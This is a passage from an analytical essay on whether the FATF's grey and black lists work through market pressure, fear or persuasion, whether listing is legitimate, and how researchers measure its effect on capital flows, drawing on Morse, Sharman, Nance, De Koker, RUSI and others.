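Now suppose the FATF puts the country on the grey list. The New York bank raises the country's risk score, which moves the local bank into a higher-risk category. The New York bank then asks who owns the local bank, what kinds of customers it has and how it checks them. When the next $50,000 arrives, the software holds it for a compliance officer, who asks for the invoice, the shipping documents and proof of who owns the furniture firm. The local bank must collect these from its customer and send them to New York. If this takes two weeks, the firm pays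 two more weeks of interest on its loan and may be late with wages.

The correspondent also has to consider whether the account is worth keeping. Suppose it earns $30,000 a year in fees and used to cost $10,000 a year to monitor. If the extra checks raise that cost to $35,000, the New York bank loses $5,000 a year. It can raise its fees or close the account, even if it has never found a suspicious payment.

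If it closes the account, the local bank must find another route for payments. A larger bank in the region may pass them through its own New York account, but it will charge a fee and run its own checks. The Chicago bank may also be reluctant to issue a letter of credit if there is no local bank it trusts to confirm the letter. The furniture maker would then have to finance production itself or ask for payment in advance from the buyer, who could easily choose a supplier elsewhere.

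In her talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Morse said that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now had one each, and that for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. She attributed the Caribbean closures to several causes, including the Basel rules.

### Why local banks lobbied in the Philippines and Thailand

In the furniture maker's case, the local bank learns of the trouble before the government does because it hears directly from its correspondent, and it can estimate what a closed account would cost. Morse finds that national banking associations often raise the alarm, sometimes with senior politicians who have never heard of the FATF. This is unusual, since banks rarely ask for more regulation. Some banks in emerging economies also tightened their own checks without waiting for their governments, to avoid being cut off.

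Morse's main evidence on what listing cost the Philippines is international bank lending to the country. Lending changed little when the Philippines first went on the grey list, but fell sharply later, as the listing continued and the FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious level. Sending remittances became more expensive over the same period, and the remittance industry became an important advocate for reform. Zerden reports that banks in the Philippines also pressed for new legislation.

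The timing supports Morse's theory, but lending did not fall at the first announcement, as it should have if banks responded automatically to the list. The delay suggests that foreign banks cared more about the prospect of a harsher listing. The chart also can't rule out other causes, because international banks cut lending for many reasons, including problems at home. Turkey's case is even harder to interpret. Lending there fell too, but the FATF was threatening to suspend Turkey's membership as well as listing it, so either threat could explain the government's eventual reforms.

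Despite the reforms, the Philippines later spent nearly four more years on the list, until the FATF removed it on 21 February 2025 (De Quiroz, 2025, *PH exits FATF grey list*). Bank lobbying may be better at getting a particular law passed than at making a government enforce it for years afterwards.

According to Morse's case study, Thailand's financial sector also relied on foreign banks, and Thai banks mobilised in support of new laws too. When Thailand was listed, a commentary by the American Foreign Policy Council noted that it had joined a group that included North Korea, Iran and Syria, and called its financial regime one of the worst in the world. Morse thinks this association adds to the financial damage, because a bank or an investor may judge a middle-income economy by the other countries on the list. The association could also embarrass a government that had lost no money, so it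 is hard to say how much of Thailand's response was due to its banks' costs.

### What should happen if the theory is right

*FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) reduces the market-enforcement claim to the hypothesis that investors flee a listed country and its economy suffers. If so, listed countries should lose money compared with similar countries that were not listed. Correspondent accounts, bank lending and payments should fall before investment in factories and other long-term projects, since banks read the lists most closely and can withdraw fastest. The black list should do more damage than the grey list, after allowing for sanctions. Listing should also have a larger effect where the law requires enhanced checks than where a notice only asks banks to consider the list.

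Mutual evaluations are public long before most listings, so an alert bank could withdraw before the listing. A study that compares only the months just before and after the announcement would miss part of the effect. Recovery after a country is removed from the list is a weaker test, because Morse expects some banks to stay away. She notes that companies remained reluctant to return to Iran even after governments had eased sanctions.

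The theory also predicts that countries that rely heavily on cross-border banking will reform fastest, and Morse reports that they do. Local banks should begin lobbying once their costs rise or their correspondent banks warn them, and new laws should follow. If governments regularly hurry to reform while foreign money keeps flowing at the same price, market punishment cannot have moved them, although the expectation of it might have.

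## The case that fear of the lists does the work

Governments might hurry to change their laws because ministers believe that banks react to the FATF's lists, even if banks take little notice of them. That belief would then produce the effect that Morse attributes to the market. Several scholars hold some version of this view, but they disagree about what moves governments. Some point to fear of losing money or reputation. Others think governments accept the FATF's expertise or learn from reviewing one another's laws, neither of which requires a list.

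Mark Nance, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, found plenty of fear among the officials he interviewed about the FATF. A German treasury official told him that countries worry about their reputation, their debt ratings and their image. When Nance asked for an example of a country suffering such losses, the official replied, "It's simply believed." None of the people Nance interviewed, who included delegates to the FATF and the regional bodies, could name an economy that a listing had harmed. They also disagreed about how a listing would cause harm. The German official thought that rating agencies considered FATF compliance, while officials in the FATF's secretariat doubted it.

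### Sharman on blacklisting as a speech act

J. C. Sharman, a political scientist who studies tax havens, treats blacklisting as a speech act, meaning a statement that changes the situation it describes. When a judge pronounces defendants guilty, they become convicts, whether or not they committed the crime. Similarly, a country becomes "non-cooperative" on the day the FATF publishes its name, even though its laws have not changed.

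Sharman examined seven tax havens, Austria and Switzerland during overlapping campaigns by the FATF and the OECD. From interviews, press reports, official documents and financial data, he concluded that blacklisting damaged countries' reputations among investors. Governments then complied because capital left or they expected it to. As Case-Ruchala and Nance summarise his argument, the label also leads influential groups inside the country to push for reform, because they fear financial losses. Well-known firms that guard their reputations may leave before a country is listed, while firms that care less about theirs may wait.

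Sharman's argument is close to Morse's theory, but in Morse's theory banks use the list as information about risk. Sharman's argument holds even if investors learn nothing new from the list, because listing changes how respectable the country looks. He found it hard to link financial losses in Liechtenstein conclusively to blacklisting, though officials and financiers there generally blamed the lists. Their belief could create pressure for reform even if it was wrong. The FATF and OECD campaigns overlapped, so it is also hard to know how much of the pressure came from each.

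A government may dislike public criticism even if it expects to lose no money. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance, Beth Simmons, another political scientist, argued in 2001 that the United States did not want to bear the burden of enforcing the rules and relied instead on peer pressure to embarrass governments. Embarrassment is hard to separate from financial fear, since one announcement can cause both. The best evidence that embarrassment matters would be a government with hardly any foreign banking that still rushed to get off the list.

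### Hülsse and Kerwer on problems and experts

Fear of listing cannot easily explain the FATF's early growth, because most of the jurisdictions taking part by 2002 had never faced a blacklist review. Some of their governments may have been persuaded that the rules were worth having.

Hülsse (2007), in *Creating Demand for Global Governance*, argues that persuasion has to establish that there is a problem before it turns to rules. A government can obey under threat or for money without agreeing that anything is wrong, but to comply voluntarily it must first believe that the problem exists and is its own. It was far from obvious that money laundering was such a problem, since no country treated it as a crime until the United States did in 1986.

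Countries outside the FATF had no part in writing its rules. They might still have accepted rules that worked, but nobody could show that the rules worked until countries had adopted them. The FATF therefore had to persuade other governments with predictions that the rules would work, and this could succeed only if those governments already wanted to stop money laundering.

Hülsse read the FATF's annual reports to see how it made its case. In the early 1990s the FATF argued that laundering could happen anywhere, even in places with little finance. It conceded that many African countries had no laundering problem yet, but warned that criminals driven out of other countries might move there. It also spoke constantly of "raising awareness", which implies that the problem is a fact others have failed to notice.

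As its mandate grew, the FATF warned of threats to financial stability and democracy as well as crime, and then of terrorism. A government could plausibly say that drug money was someone else's concern, but it was much harder to say that about terrorism.

By 1995 the FATF was reporting that the whole world now recognised the threat, which made any government that disagreed look isolated. But Simmons saw little such awareness in East Asia as late as 2001. Hülsse did not examine whether other governments accepted the FATF's view, so his evidence shows that the FATF tried to persuade them, but not whether it succeeded.

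In *Global Standards in Action*, Hülsse and Kerwer (2007) consider why governments might accept the FATF's solution. They draw on organisation scholars in Stockholm who describe standards as expert knowledge stored as rules. A government with few specialists saves effort by copying a ready-made standard, and can point to it if someone later criticises its laws. The experts rarely have to win an argument, because other people assume they know more.

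More than 130 experts from ministries, police forces and regulators took part in the FATF's first year of work. Finance ministries and regulators ran the process, with little involvement from foreign ministries. Hülsse and Kerwer think this made it easier for countries outside the FATF to accept its rules, because the experts seemed to represent a cause rather than a foreign government. But much of Hülsse and Kerwer's evidence is the FATF's description of itself, and a finance ministry in a small country may have seen the experts as officials of the G7.

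They allow a limited role for force. A large government or the IMF can strengthen a standard that already has some authority, but a body that itself threatens countries damages its claim to be impartial. They concede that the blacklist of 2000 raised compliance considerably, but call it untypical of the FATF. That judgement looks weaker now, because the present lists began three years after they wrote and have lasted for sixteen. Expertise may still have made the lists more acceptable, since most listings now start from an expert evaluation.

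### Nance on learning among peers

Nance attributes the FATF's influence to what legal scholars call "experimentalist governance", in which members agree on broad goals, let each country decide how to meet them, compare results and revise the goals. On this account, officials comply partly because they help shape the rules and come to see the point of them.

Delegates from Mexico and the United States told Nance about times when evaluators had rated one of their laws non-compliant. The delegates explained to the other members how the law worked in their country, and the members raised the rating to partially compliant. The reviewers learned something about the law, and the country had a reason to take the discussion seriously.

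The FATF also changed its rules in response to experience. In the 2000s it developed a "risk-based approach", under which banks match the extent of their checks to the level of risk. Officials drafted the guidance with 29 banking and securities industry representatives. Evaluators later found that most countries were exempting small financial businesses with little or no evidence that the risk was low. In 2011 the FATF responded by publishing examples of better practice. One was a British rule that exempted a business only if, among other conditions, its annual turnover from the financial activity was no more than £64,000 and no customer made more than one transaction above €1,000.

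Nance describes the lists mainly as a way to bring a government back into this process. The grey list fits that description fairly well, since it covers countries that have agreed to cooperate. He also argues that the FATF has had less influence when it put enforcement ahead of learning, as it did with the first blacklist.

Learning helps to explain why the Recommendations have improved and why the officials involved defend them. It does less to explain why a government ignores advice for years and acts only when a listing is close. Nance's interviewees usually began by stressing knowledge and persuasion, then quickly added that the FATF also needed the threat of enforcement.

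### The lists as a rational myth

Many practitioners, then, thought the threat of listing was essential but could not name anyone it had hurt. Nance and Devin Case-Ruchala, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina at Asheville, explain this by calling the lists a "rational myth".

The idea comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many procedures because society regards them as the proper way to do things. An organisation gains legitimacy just by having such a procedure, so its members seldom check whether it achieves its purpose. The procedure is "rational" because it looks technical and impersonal, and a "myth" because people take its effects for granted. Compliance is often ceremonial. For example, a company might earn an environmental management certificate while its factory runs much as before.

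Something similar happens with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC cannot set the world price of oil, but its members and their customers often act as if it could. This gives the members influence they would not otherwise have.

Case-Ruchala and Nance see formal procedures but little checking of results at each level of the FATF's system. The FATF has a long assessment manual and trained evaluators, but it does not track what listing does to a country's finances. Governments pass the required laws without ensuring that banks apply them, and banks adopt the required policies without checking whether results change. In their regressions, they found no systematic link between listing and four kinds of financial flow. They conclude that governments comply, at least on paper, to avoid a punishment that rarely happens.

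Sharman's argument allows for real losses, because a bad reputation can drive investors away, but a rational myth doesn't require any. It also doesn't require anyone to accept the FATF's view of the problem, since a finance minister could think the Recommendations useless and still fear the list.

### How banks judge their customers

If the lists are a myth, banks must have some reason not to act on them. Case-Ruchala and Nance looked for that reason in seven interviews, most of which lasted about 90 minutes. They began with an expert who had worked in law enforcement, regulation and large banks. The expert then introduced them to people at companies that help banks investigate customers.

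These interviews suggested that the FATF's lists compete with many others. One interviewee named lists from the US sanctions office, the European Union, the Bank of England and the United Nations, and said there were plenty more. A compliance officer had earlier told the researchers Anthony Amicelle and Elida Jacobsen that the lists' titles alone filled 35 pages at twelve to a page, or about 420 lists. Some lists rank every country, while others name only the worst. Even the money-laundering lists differ on which countries are risky.

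Banks also buy information about individual customers. The data company LexisNexis advertised a database with more than five million profiles of people and companies, updated daily and covering sixty categories of risk. During one interview, a vendor used its software to trace the business links between Yahya Jammeh, the exiled former ruler of The Gambia, and a house in Maryland.

Suppose a bank has two customers in the same grey-listed country. One is a furniture exporter with ten years of ordinary invoices, and the other is a shell company that a minister's brother secretly owns. The FATF's label is the same for both, but the bank can use a vendor's profiles to tell them apart. It can then keep the exporter and drop the shell company, and the total money entering the country may hardly change.

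Staff at the screening companies said their software did not give the FATF's lists much weight. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, publishes a questionnaire for checking a foreign bank that wants a correspondent account. Nine of its 107 questions mention the FATF, but none mentions the lists.

The seven interviews were all with people at Western or global institutions, so they cannot represent the whole industry, and the vendors have a commercial reason to say that their data is better than a free public list. The questionnaire is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a bank in New York can look up whether Kenya is on the grey list without asking a Kenyan bank.

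### Country scores still change on the day of listing

Compliance systems use the country label alongside detailed customer data, so the label still matters. One company that Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed sold country-risk ratings that combined the FATF's findings with ratings from the World Bank, the US State Department, the United Nations and the anti-corruption group Transparency International. A bank that buys such a rating is using the FATF's list even if its staff never look at the list.

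A customer's own record usually changes slowly, but a listing can raise the score of every customer in a country on the same day. Suppose a bank scores customers from 0 to 100 and makes enhanced checks on anyone who reaches 60. If the listing adds five points, a customer on 57 faces the checks and a customer on 30 does not. A list with little weight in the software could therefore be burdensome for some customers and make no difference to most. Where the law requires enhanced checks on all business with a country, as it does for countries on the EU's list, the bank must make them whatever weight its software gives the listing.

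The interviews therefore give good reason to doubt that banks automatically leave a country when it is listed. They provide much less evidence about delays and extra costs, which can hurt a small bank or exporter without showing up in national totals.

Case-Ruchala and Nance suggested other reasons why people might believe in the lists despite the missing evidence. A listing could cost a country loans and investments it would otherwise have received, and such losses are harder to see than money being withdrawn. Or the lists may have done more damage in the past, and officials may not have changed their minds since. Today's fear would be a mistake only in the second case. Officials might also fear punishment by the United States, in which case they could be right to worry even if the market ignored the list.

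### Could another body rely on fear?

A government cannot easily test whether its fear is justified. If lending falls after a listing, officials will probably blame the list, as they did in Liechtenstein, because they cannot see what would have happened without it. If the government reforms in time to avoid a listing, it does not learn whether the listing would have hurt. A finance minister also has little reason to experiment, because the minister would be blamed if money left the country but would suffer much less for passing a law that turned out to be unnecessary.

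Research has done little to weaken the belief so far. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance, the economist Robert Kudrle found in 2009 that blacklisting had no consistent effect on tax havens' banking, yet the G20 called for regular public lists that same year. The belief would probably suffer more if a country with large international banks openly refused to reform, stayed on the list for years and still borrowed as cheaply as before, because other governments would notice.

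The belief could also be self-fulfilling. If each bank expects the others to leave a listed country, it has a reason to leave first, whatever it thinks of the country's laws. A test would then find real losses, and it would be hard to tell whether fear of losses or the losses themselves had caused the reforms.

A new body could copy the FATF's rulebook fairly quickly, but the belief that being listed would hurt a country took much longer to develop. The FATF spent more than ten years persuading governments and evaluating its own members before it published its first list. By then, its members controlled the financial markets that other countries depended on, so the threat seemed plausible even to people who had never seen it carried out.

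Many people also now earn their living from the rules. Tsingou's *New governors on the block* describes networks of regulators and police officers that cooperate and compete over standards, and bank compliance departments that have to satisfy both groups. Governments hire consultants to help them prepare for evaluations. All these people have professional reasons to take the FATF's judgements seriously, and a new body would start without them.

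Such a belief would also be hard to create on purpose. The FATF's members seem to have believed in their own threat, whereas officials who planned to rely on a myth would know they were bluffing. The first government to defy them would force them either to arrange a real punishment or to reveal that there was none.

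## The case that listing is illegitimate

Listing pressures governments to adopt rules that most of them did not write, whether banks actually punish listed countries or governments only fear that they will. Critics say the FATF has no right to do this because most listed countries have no vote on the rules and do not accept them freely, innocent people suffer much of the harm, and no outside body can overturn a listing. The complaints about votes and appeals are largely correct. The complaint about consent is stronger for the black list than for the grey list. Innocent people do suffer, but much of the harm comes from the rules themselves and would continue without the lists.

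### Votes and seats

None of the 21 jurisdictions on the two lists after October 2026 is an FATF member in its own right. Two have indirect representation: Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is a member, and the British Virgin Islands are a territory of the United Kingdom. The FATF has also listed members, including South Africa and Türkiye, but those governments could help write the rules they were failing to meet.

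The imbalance is greatest in Africa, where South Africa is the only member. In the last round of evaluations, 22 of the continent's 54 states went on the grey list, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association. In February 2024, sub-Saharan countries made up 12 of the 21 jurisdictions on the list, according to RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* (2024). Briot-Hadar (2026), in *GAFI : l'Afrique sort de la liste grise*, counts eight African countries that left between October 2025 and October 2026, and only four of the 18 still listed are African. It is now harder to argue that the list falls mainly on Africa, but the countries that left, apart from South Africa, still have no vote.

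In *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* (2017), Yusef Al-Jarani, then a Yale law student, argues that the poorest countries have almost no chance of joining the FATF because its membership policy favours large economies. He thinks this exclusion affects the rules, which assume conditions that many poor countries lack, such as electronic banking and photo identification. The FATF conceded part of this in its 2008 guidance for countries with few resources, which U4 quotes as saying that the standards "presume a level of formality in the economy".

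Not all scholars who study this poor fit want governments to resist the rules. In *FATF's listing approach and the collective action problem*, Uhumuavbi uses Nigeria to argue that evaluators should adapt their assessments to a country's circumstances. Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri, who co-edited the book containing that chapter, wrote her doctorate on how African countries comply with the rules. To improve Nigeria's compliance, she recommends in *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework* that it train judges alongside prosecutors, issue sentencing guidelines and get agencies to share data.

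The FATF's main reply is that non-members take part through the regional bodies (FSRBs). Its own principles say that it "depends on input from the FSRBs as much as from its own members". But U4 cites a scholar, Moraes, who found that the regional bodies spend most of their effort on checking compliance and have much less influence over the rules' content. One of U4's examples supports this finding. After a Namibian delegate raised poaching, the body for eastern and southern Africa studied how wildlife criminals launder their money. The study helped the region apply the existing rules to a local crime, but it did not change the rules.

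The FATF's guest scheme for individual non-members goes a little further. The Cayman Islands and Senegal joined the October 2024 Plenary, according to The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary, marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring*. Kenya followed, and Jamaica and Nigeria attended for the first time a year later, according to FATF (2025). Kenya was on the grey list at the time, so a listed country can now attend when members discuss the lists, though it still cannot block a decision. The five guests are also a small share of the more than 160 non-member jurisdictions. In June 2026 the FATF also admitted as an observer the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and financial regulators from 83 developing economies.

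The Security Council endorsed the Recommendations in a 2005 resolution, which defenders can also cite, but few of the countries the FATF lists have a seat on the Council either. The resolution came five years before the present lists began, and it did not endorse any particular way of punishing those who break the rules.

A more direct defence is that equal votes would weaken the rules. U4 attributes this argument to Stephenson, who thinks strong rules matter more than an inclusive institution. The concern is reasonable while the Plenary acts by consensus, because every new member gains a veto, and a government that profits from secrecy could use it. But there are options short of a veto for everyone. FACTI, a UN panel on financial accountability, proposed that groups of countries share seats, much as they do on the IMF's Executive Board. Members could also give the new seats votes without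 vetoes.

It is also debatable whether outsiders are entitled to a vote. The European Union sets safety rules for imported food without giving exporting countries a vote, and few people think this is wrong, because exporters can sell elsewhere and the EU is protecting its own consumers. The FATF's members could say the same about access to their banks. But the comparison fits rules on cross-border payments better than rules on how a country supervises its own estate agents, casinos and charities, most of whose customers may never send money abroad. Governments that have to rewrite so much domestic law have a good claim to a say in its content.

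### Consent and pressure

The FATF's standard wording is that a grey-listed country "has committed to implement an Action Plan". But a country that refuses risks being blacklisted, so the commitment does not show that it had an acceptable alternative. Al-Jarani doubts that any low-income country would adopt the rules without some coercion. IFC Review's *Why FATF's workstream on unintended consequences matters to IFCs* describes small states as "compelled to adopt these externally-made standards or face blacklisting". The magazine covers offshore financial centres, which have a commercial interest in looser rules.

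Coercion means threatening to make a country worse off to change what it does. Some of the pressure on a listed country is not coercion. A bank that turns down a customer it considers too risky is using its ordinary freedom to choose its customers. An organisation that publishes accurate findings about a country's laws is giving information, even if banks then decide to leave.

By this definition, the measures against Iran and North Korea are clearly coercive, because the FATF asks governments to restrict what banks may do. A published mutual evaluation is much closer to information. The grey list is harder to classify, because the FATF describes it as a factor for banks to weigh but also uses it to hold governments to a timetable.

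In *FATF greylisting* (2024), the legal scholar Louis de Koker argues that if listing were meant to warn banks about risk, it should happen when an evaluation first reveals the problems. South Africa had 67 actions to complete after its evaluation was adopted in June 2021. The FATF did not list the country until February 2023, when eight "strategic deficiencies" remained and the FATF was praising its progress. The EU added South Africa to its own high-risk list that May. In October the FATF raised 18 of the country's 20 poor technical ratings, and in December the United Kingdom added South Africa to its list.

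De Koker concludes that listing punishes countries while they are fixing the problem, and that the British and European lists cannot be responses to genuine concern about risk. The dates support his second conclusion, especially for the British list. His count of the remaining problems is less persuasive, because fixing one strategic deficiency can take several actions, and those left until last may be the most serious. The delay before listing also gives a country the chance to avoid the list, but that purpose makes sense only if the list is meant as a threat.

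The British and European lists also require banks to make extra checks, so a bank in Paris that asks a customer in a listed country for more documents does so at least partly because it has to. These lists do not always match the FATF's current one. The FATF removed the United Arab Emirates from its grey list in February 2024, but in April the European Parliament voted to keep the country on the EU's list. De Koker asks why the EU's members had agreed to the removal if they doubted that the country deserved it.

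Coercion can still be justified. If a country's banks hide money stolen elsewhere, its weak laws hurt people in other countries, and those countries' governments have good reason to press for change. This argument applies much better to a large offshore centre than to a small economy with few foreign links. De Koker observes that listed countries generally do not hold the largest shares of the world's criminal money. He thinks that if a small country is listed because of its offshore banks, its action plan should deal mainly with those banks and leave alone weaknesses that threaten nobody abroad.

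The FATF partly addressed De Koker's objection in October 2024, soon after he wrote, when it eased the criteria for the poorest countries. But he had proposed adding six to twelve months of preparation for every country, or ideally setting a fair period for each, so the change does not meet his wider objection.

### Remittances, charities and the poor

In 2021 the FATF began to study the harm its standards might be causing. Cenfri's *The FATF standards and the unintended consequences* (2021) lists four concerns that the FATF identified: de-risking, the exclusion of people from financial services, the suppression of non-profit organisations and threats to human rights. The FATF attributed these to "incorrect implementation", which puts the blame on governments and banks. Critics reply that the FATF's methods encourage both to go too far in applying the standards.

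Vanuatu is among the clearest cases of harm after a listing. A 2015 evaluation found serious weaknesses, and the FATF put the country on its grey list. Australian and American banks then closed accounts there, according to a source cited by U4. Parliament quickly changed the law and the FATF removed Vanuatu from the grey list, but the EU kept it on its own list. According to the same source, Vanuatu's banks and exporters now face tighter standards than those in Australia or Canada. The sequence suggests that the listing contributed to the account closures, although banks also had reason to leave because of Vanuatu's small banking market and its reputation as a tax haven.

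In other cases the rules caused harm without a listing. Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, closed the accounts of companies that sent money to Somalia, where many families live on remittances. A money-transfer company needs a bank account to deposit its customers' money and settle with its partners abroad. If it loses the account, a Somali worker in Melbourne has to find a more expensive service or an informal one. Al-Jarani blames the closures on banks' fear of the general rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, and abolishing the grey list would not remove that fear.

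The same is true of much of the harm to charities. Al-Jarani cites research that found that accounting burdens and fear of legal consequences had reduced grants to politically sensitive places such as Somalia. The American Civil Liberties Union found that US policies had created a "climate of fear" around charitable giving by Muslims. Those policies were American law, and some of it was stricter than anything the FATF requires.

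Listing can also slow ordinary business. Maslen (2023), in *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, reports that extra checks delayed payments after Mauritius was listed in 2020. She also cites De Koker and two colleagues, who found that development aid tended to fall after a grey-listing. This is a correlation, and donors may have been reacting to the same bad government that led to the listing. Commentators cited by U4 warned that blacklisting Myanmar would lead international charities to cut funds for local groups and would make it harder for Burmese people abroad to open bank accounts. They expected ordinary people to suffer more than the military government, but they were writing soon after the listing and could not yet measure its effects.

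A government's efforts to leave the list may shut more people out of the financial system than the listing itself. RUSI's *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion* (2026) reaches this conclusion from interviews in Nigeria and with people in other previously listed countries. A government in a hurry might order banks to check every customer's identity more strictly before most villagers have identity cards. Banks that fear a fine may then turn villagers away or close rural branches. RUSI recommends introducing such rules gradually. It also acknowledges that no consistent statistics show how grey-listing changes people's access to finance, and suggests that countries compare access before and after a listing. The interviews show how the harm can happen, but estimating how many people it affects would require such comparisons.

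Reform also takes money and staff from other work. Al-Jarani cites research by Sharman and a co-author on three small economies, Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu, between 2002 and 2005. The rules cost Vanuatu about $1.6 million a year, or 0.4 percent of its national income, and Barbados up to $11.4 million. The researchers concluded that the costs far exceeded the benefits in all three countries. The IMF's aid for such reforms later came to about $6.5 million a year for more than 30 countries, or roughly $200,000 each. Al-Jarani also quotes Sharman as saying that African and Caribbean governments diverted money from AIDS programmes to meet the FATF's standards, but gives no figures.

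The costs bring some benefits. South Africa's government budgeted 14 billion rand, about $740 million, for agencies that fight financial crime, according to Maslen, and many South Africans would want those agencies to be stronger regardless of the FATF. The complaint about costs is more convincing where a country has little money laundering and few trained officials. De Koker adds that effectiveness scores often reflect a country's wealth, so a poor country may be listed repeatedly unless someone else pays for the staff.

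### When governments use the rules against critics

Some governments have used the rules to restrict organisations they dislike. A law against terrorist financing can let officials inspect a charity's accounts, freeze its money or refuse to register it. A government facing an evaluation can then describe a crackdown on its critics as compliance with the rules.

Before it was listed, South Africa considered a draft law to meet the FATF's requirements, which would have severely restricted civil society. It reconsidered, but critics have accused the FATF of "sitting idly by" while other countries passed such laws to avoid the grey list (Daily Maverick, 2023). Critics called one of those laws "a government tool to silence peaceful critics".

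The governments that pass these laws are mainly responsible for them, and some would have found another excuse. But the FATF's incentives make its rules a more useful excuse. *Good Intentions*, a 2021 commentary by RUSI, calls the process asymmetric because a country can be listed for doing too little but faces no penalty for applying the rules too harshly or abusing them for political purposes. A cautious finance minister therefore has a reason to choose the stricter law. RUSI suggests using countries' dislike of listing to discourage abuse as well.

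The FATF has changed its rules in response to some of these complaints. Recommendation 8, on charities, had encouraged governments to treat the whole sector as suspect. The FATF revised it in June 2016 to focus on the organisations at real risk of abuse by terrorists, and refined it in 2023. The 2016 revision took years. A 2021 RUSI commentary, co-written by someone who had worked on that revision, described the FATF's progress on such problems as "glacial, at best". The FATF can act much faster when it finds a new risk, such as cryptocurrencies.

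The FATF was also slow to add a humanitarian exemption to Recommendation 6. It did so in June 2026, but the first of the two Security Council resolutions that the exemption incorporates dates from December 2022. The exemption should stop governments from using sanctions on terrorists to block food, medicine and other basic aid. It does not require banks to keep charities as customers, so a relief group can still lose its account if its bank thinks the checks cost too much.

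The FATF has published guidance on access to finance since 2011 and made the subject a priority from 2024 to 2026. It also strengthened Recommendation 1, on matching rules to risk, to encourage simpler checks for low-risk customers. A bank could, for example, let a farmer without a passport open an account with a low limit on payments. But this permission does little for the farmer if the bank still expects inspectors to punish leniency. RUSI's 2026 paper therefore recommends that regulators accept a bank's reasoned judgement and that the FATF include experts on financial access in its evaluation teams.

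### No appeal outside the FATF

A country can dispute its evaluation at several stages before the Plenary, but representatives of other governments in the same network always make the decision. U4 cites van Duyne and colleagues, who object that countries cannot formally challenge the final decision. They see this as a failure to separate powers, since the Plenary writes the rules, judges whether countries have followed them and decides the penalty.

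No treaty gives an international court power over the FATF's decisions. A listed government can complain to other governments, but a charity or remittance company that loses its bank account has no standing in the FATF's process. It can ask a national court to review the bank's decision, but a review would not remove the listing that prompted the decision.

Outside review would matter less if the FATF's staff and president were clearly independent. According to U4, David Lewis, formerly the FATF's most senior official, complained after he left that member governments constantly pressed him to fill secretariat posts with their own staff instead of hiring by open competition. He also criticised the informal way in which members select the president. These are one former official's complaints, and the public cannot easily check them because the committee that prepares the lists meets in private.

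The FATF's defenders can answer that its judgements are technical. Experts from several countries check each report, and judges with no training in bank supervision might do worse. A court case could also outlast the listing. These are fair arguments against a full appeal on every rating, but not against having someone outside the Plenary investigate mistakes and unfair treatment. RUSI proposes an ombudsperson, an independent official who would receive complaints and monitor how the FATF deals with the harm its standards cause. Such an official could publish findings without the power to change a rating.

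National institutions could also do some of this work. *Enhancing integrity in the implementation of FATF recommendations* (2024) considers whether Australia should have an "integrity branch" of government to examine laws that originate in bodies such as the FATF. The chapter warns against letting pressure for uniform rules erode a country's own lawmaking. Australia is a founding member with a vote, so adding seats at the FATF would not solve this problem, but giving national legislatures enough time to debate and amend such laws might.

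### Whether results excuse the procedure

Many people accept unelected central banks because they expect them to control inflation better than elected politicians would. Listing can be defended by its results in the same way. By June 2023 the FATF had publicly identified 98 jurisdictions, and 72 of them had made the reforms it required, according to FATF figures that Maslen cites. If those reforms protect people from fraud, corruption and terrorism, the benefits might outweigh the lack of votes and appeals.

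But the FATF decides when a country has reformed enough, so the figure of 72 counts completed action plans rather than reductions in crime. Some reforms also don't last. Uganda passed a series of laws and left the grey list in November 2017, but returned in February 2020 after a poor evaluation. A UN office that advises on African affairs, cited by U4, says that some governments rushed through laws under threat of sanctions and later failed to apply them because they lacked money, expertise or political will.

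Even if listing produced good results, they would also justify only as much pressure as was needed to get them. De Koker accepts that the FATF needs a way to enforce its rules, but thinks the black list and published evaluations might be enough without the grey list in its present form. He objects to action plans that require "sustained" improvement, which he says keep countries on the list for at least three years. South Africa left after 32 months and Monaco after 28, so he overstates the minimum, but a country may still spend many months collecting proof of reforms it has already made.

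Al-Jarani would rely more on rewards. He suggests rich countries pay a larger share of the costs, and perhaps pay governments a bonus for each terrorist attack the rules help prevent. Nobody could count prevented attacks reliably, and a government might exaggerate a plot to collect the money. Paying for trained investigators and identity cards would be easier to check. Unlike the threat of listing, it would also help countries that want to comply but cannot afford to.

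## Does listing reduce a country's access to money?

Listing probably reduces the money that reaches some countries, especially developing economies with close financial ties abroad. Some researchers find no clear effect, while others find a fall in capital inflows as severe as many countries suffered in the global financial crisis. Their results differ partly because they measure different kinds of money, have large gaps in their data, and cannot easily separate the effect of a listing from that of the problems that led to it.

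### Why the effect is hard to measure

The FATF lists countries because they have problems, and those problems can drive money away on their own. Greece is an extreme case. It was listed from February 2010 to June 2011, according to Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). Greece was in a debt crisis at the time, which gave foreign lenders a much stronger reason to stay away than its money-laundering laws did. A simple comparison of lending before and after the listing would count the effects of the debt crisis as effects of the listing.

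Timing also makes the effect of listing hard to measure. A study has to start well before the listing to count banks that leave early, but that longer period will also include elections, bank failures and other events unrelated to the FATF.

Researchers also have few listings to study, and many happened at once. More than 20 countries went on the list in February 2010, soon after the financial crisis, so any trouble that developing countries shared at the time can look like a result of listing. Such coincidences can distort estimates for a single country, such as those for Pakistan, even more.

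Most researchers deal with this by comparing each country with itself at other times and adjusting for changes that affected every country. This accounts for permanent differences, such as Thailand always attracting more foreign money than Yemen. To account for a crisis that hits one country just as the FATF lists it, researchers also add control variables, such as inflation or credit ratings, but many listed countries publish few quarterly statistics.

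### Payments from abroad

Payment records are the closest thing to direct evidence of how banks react. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used monthly counts of cross-border payments between bank customers from 2004 to 2014. The counts came from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After a grey-listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by 7 to 10 percent, but the number it sent did not change consistently.

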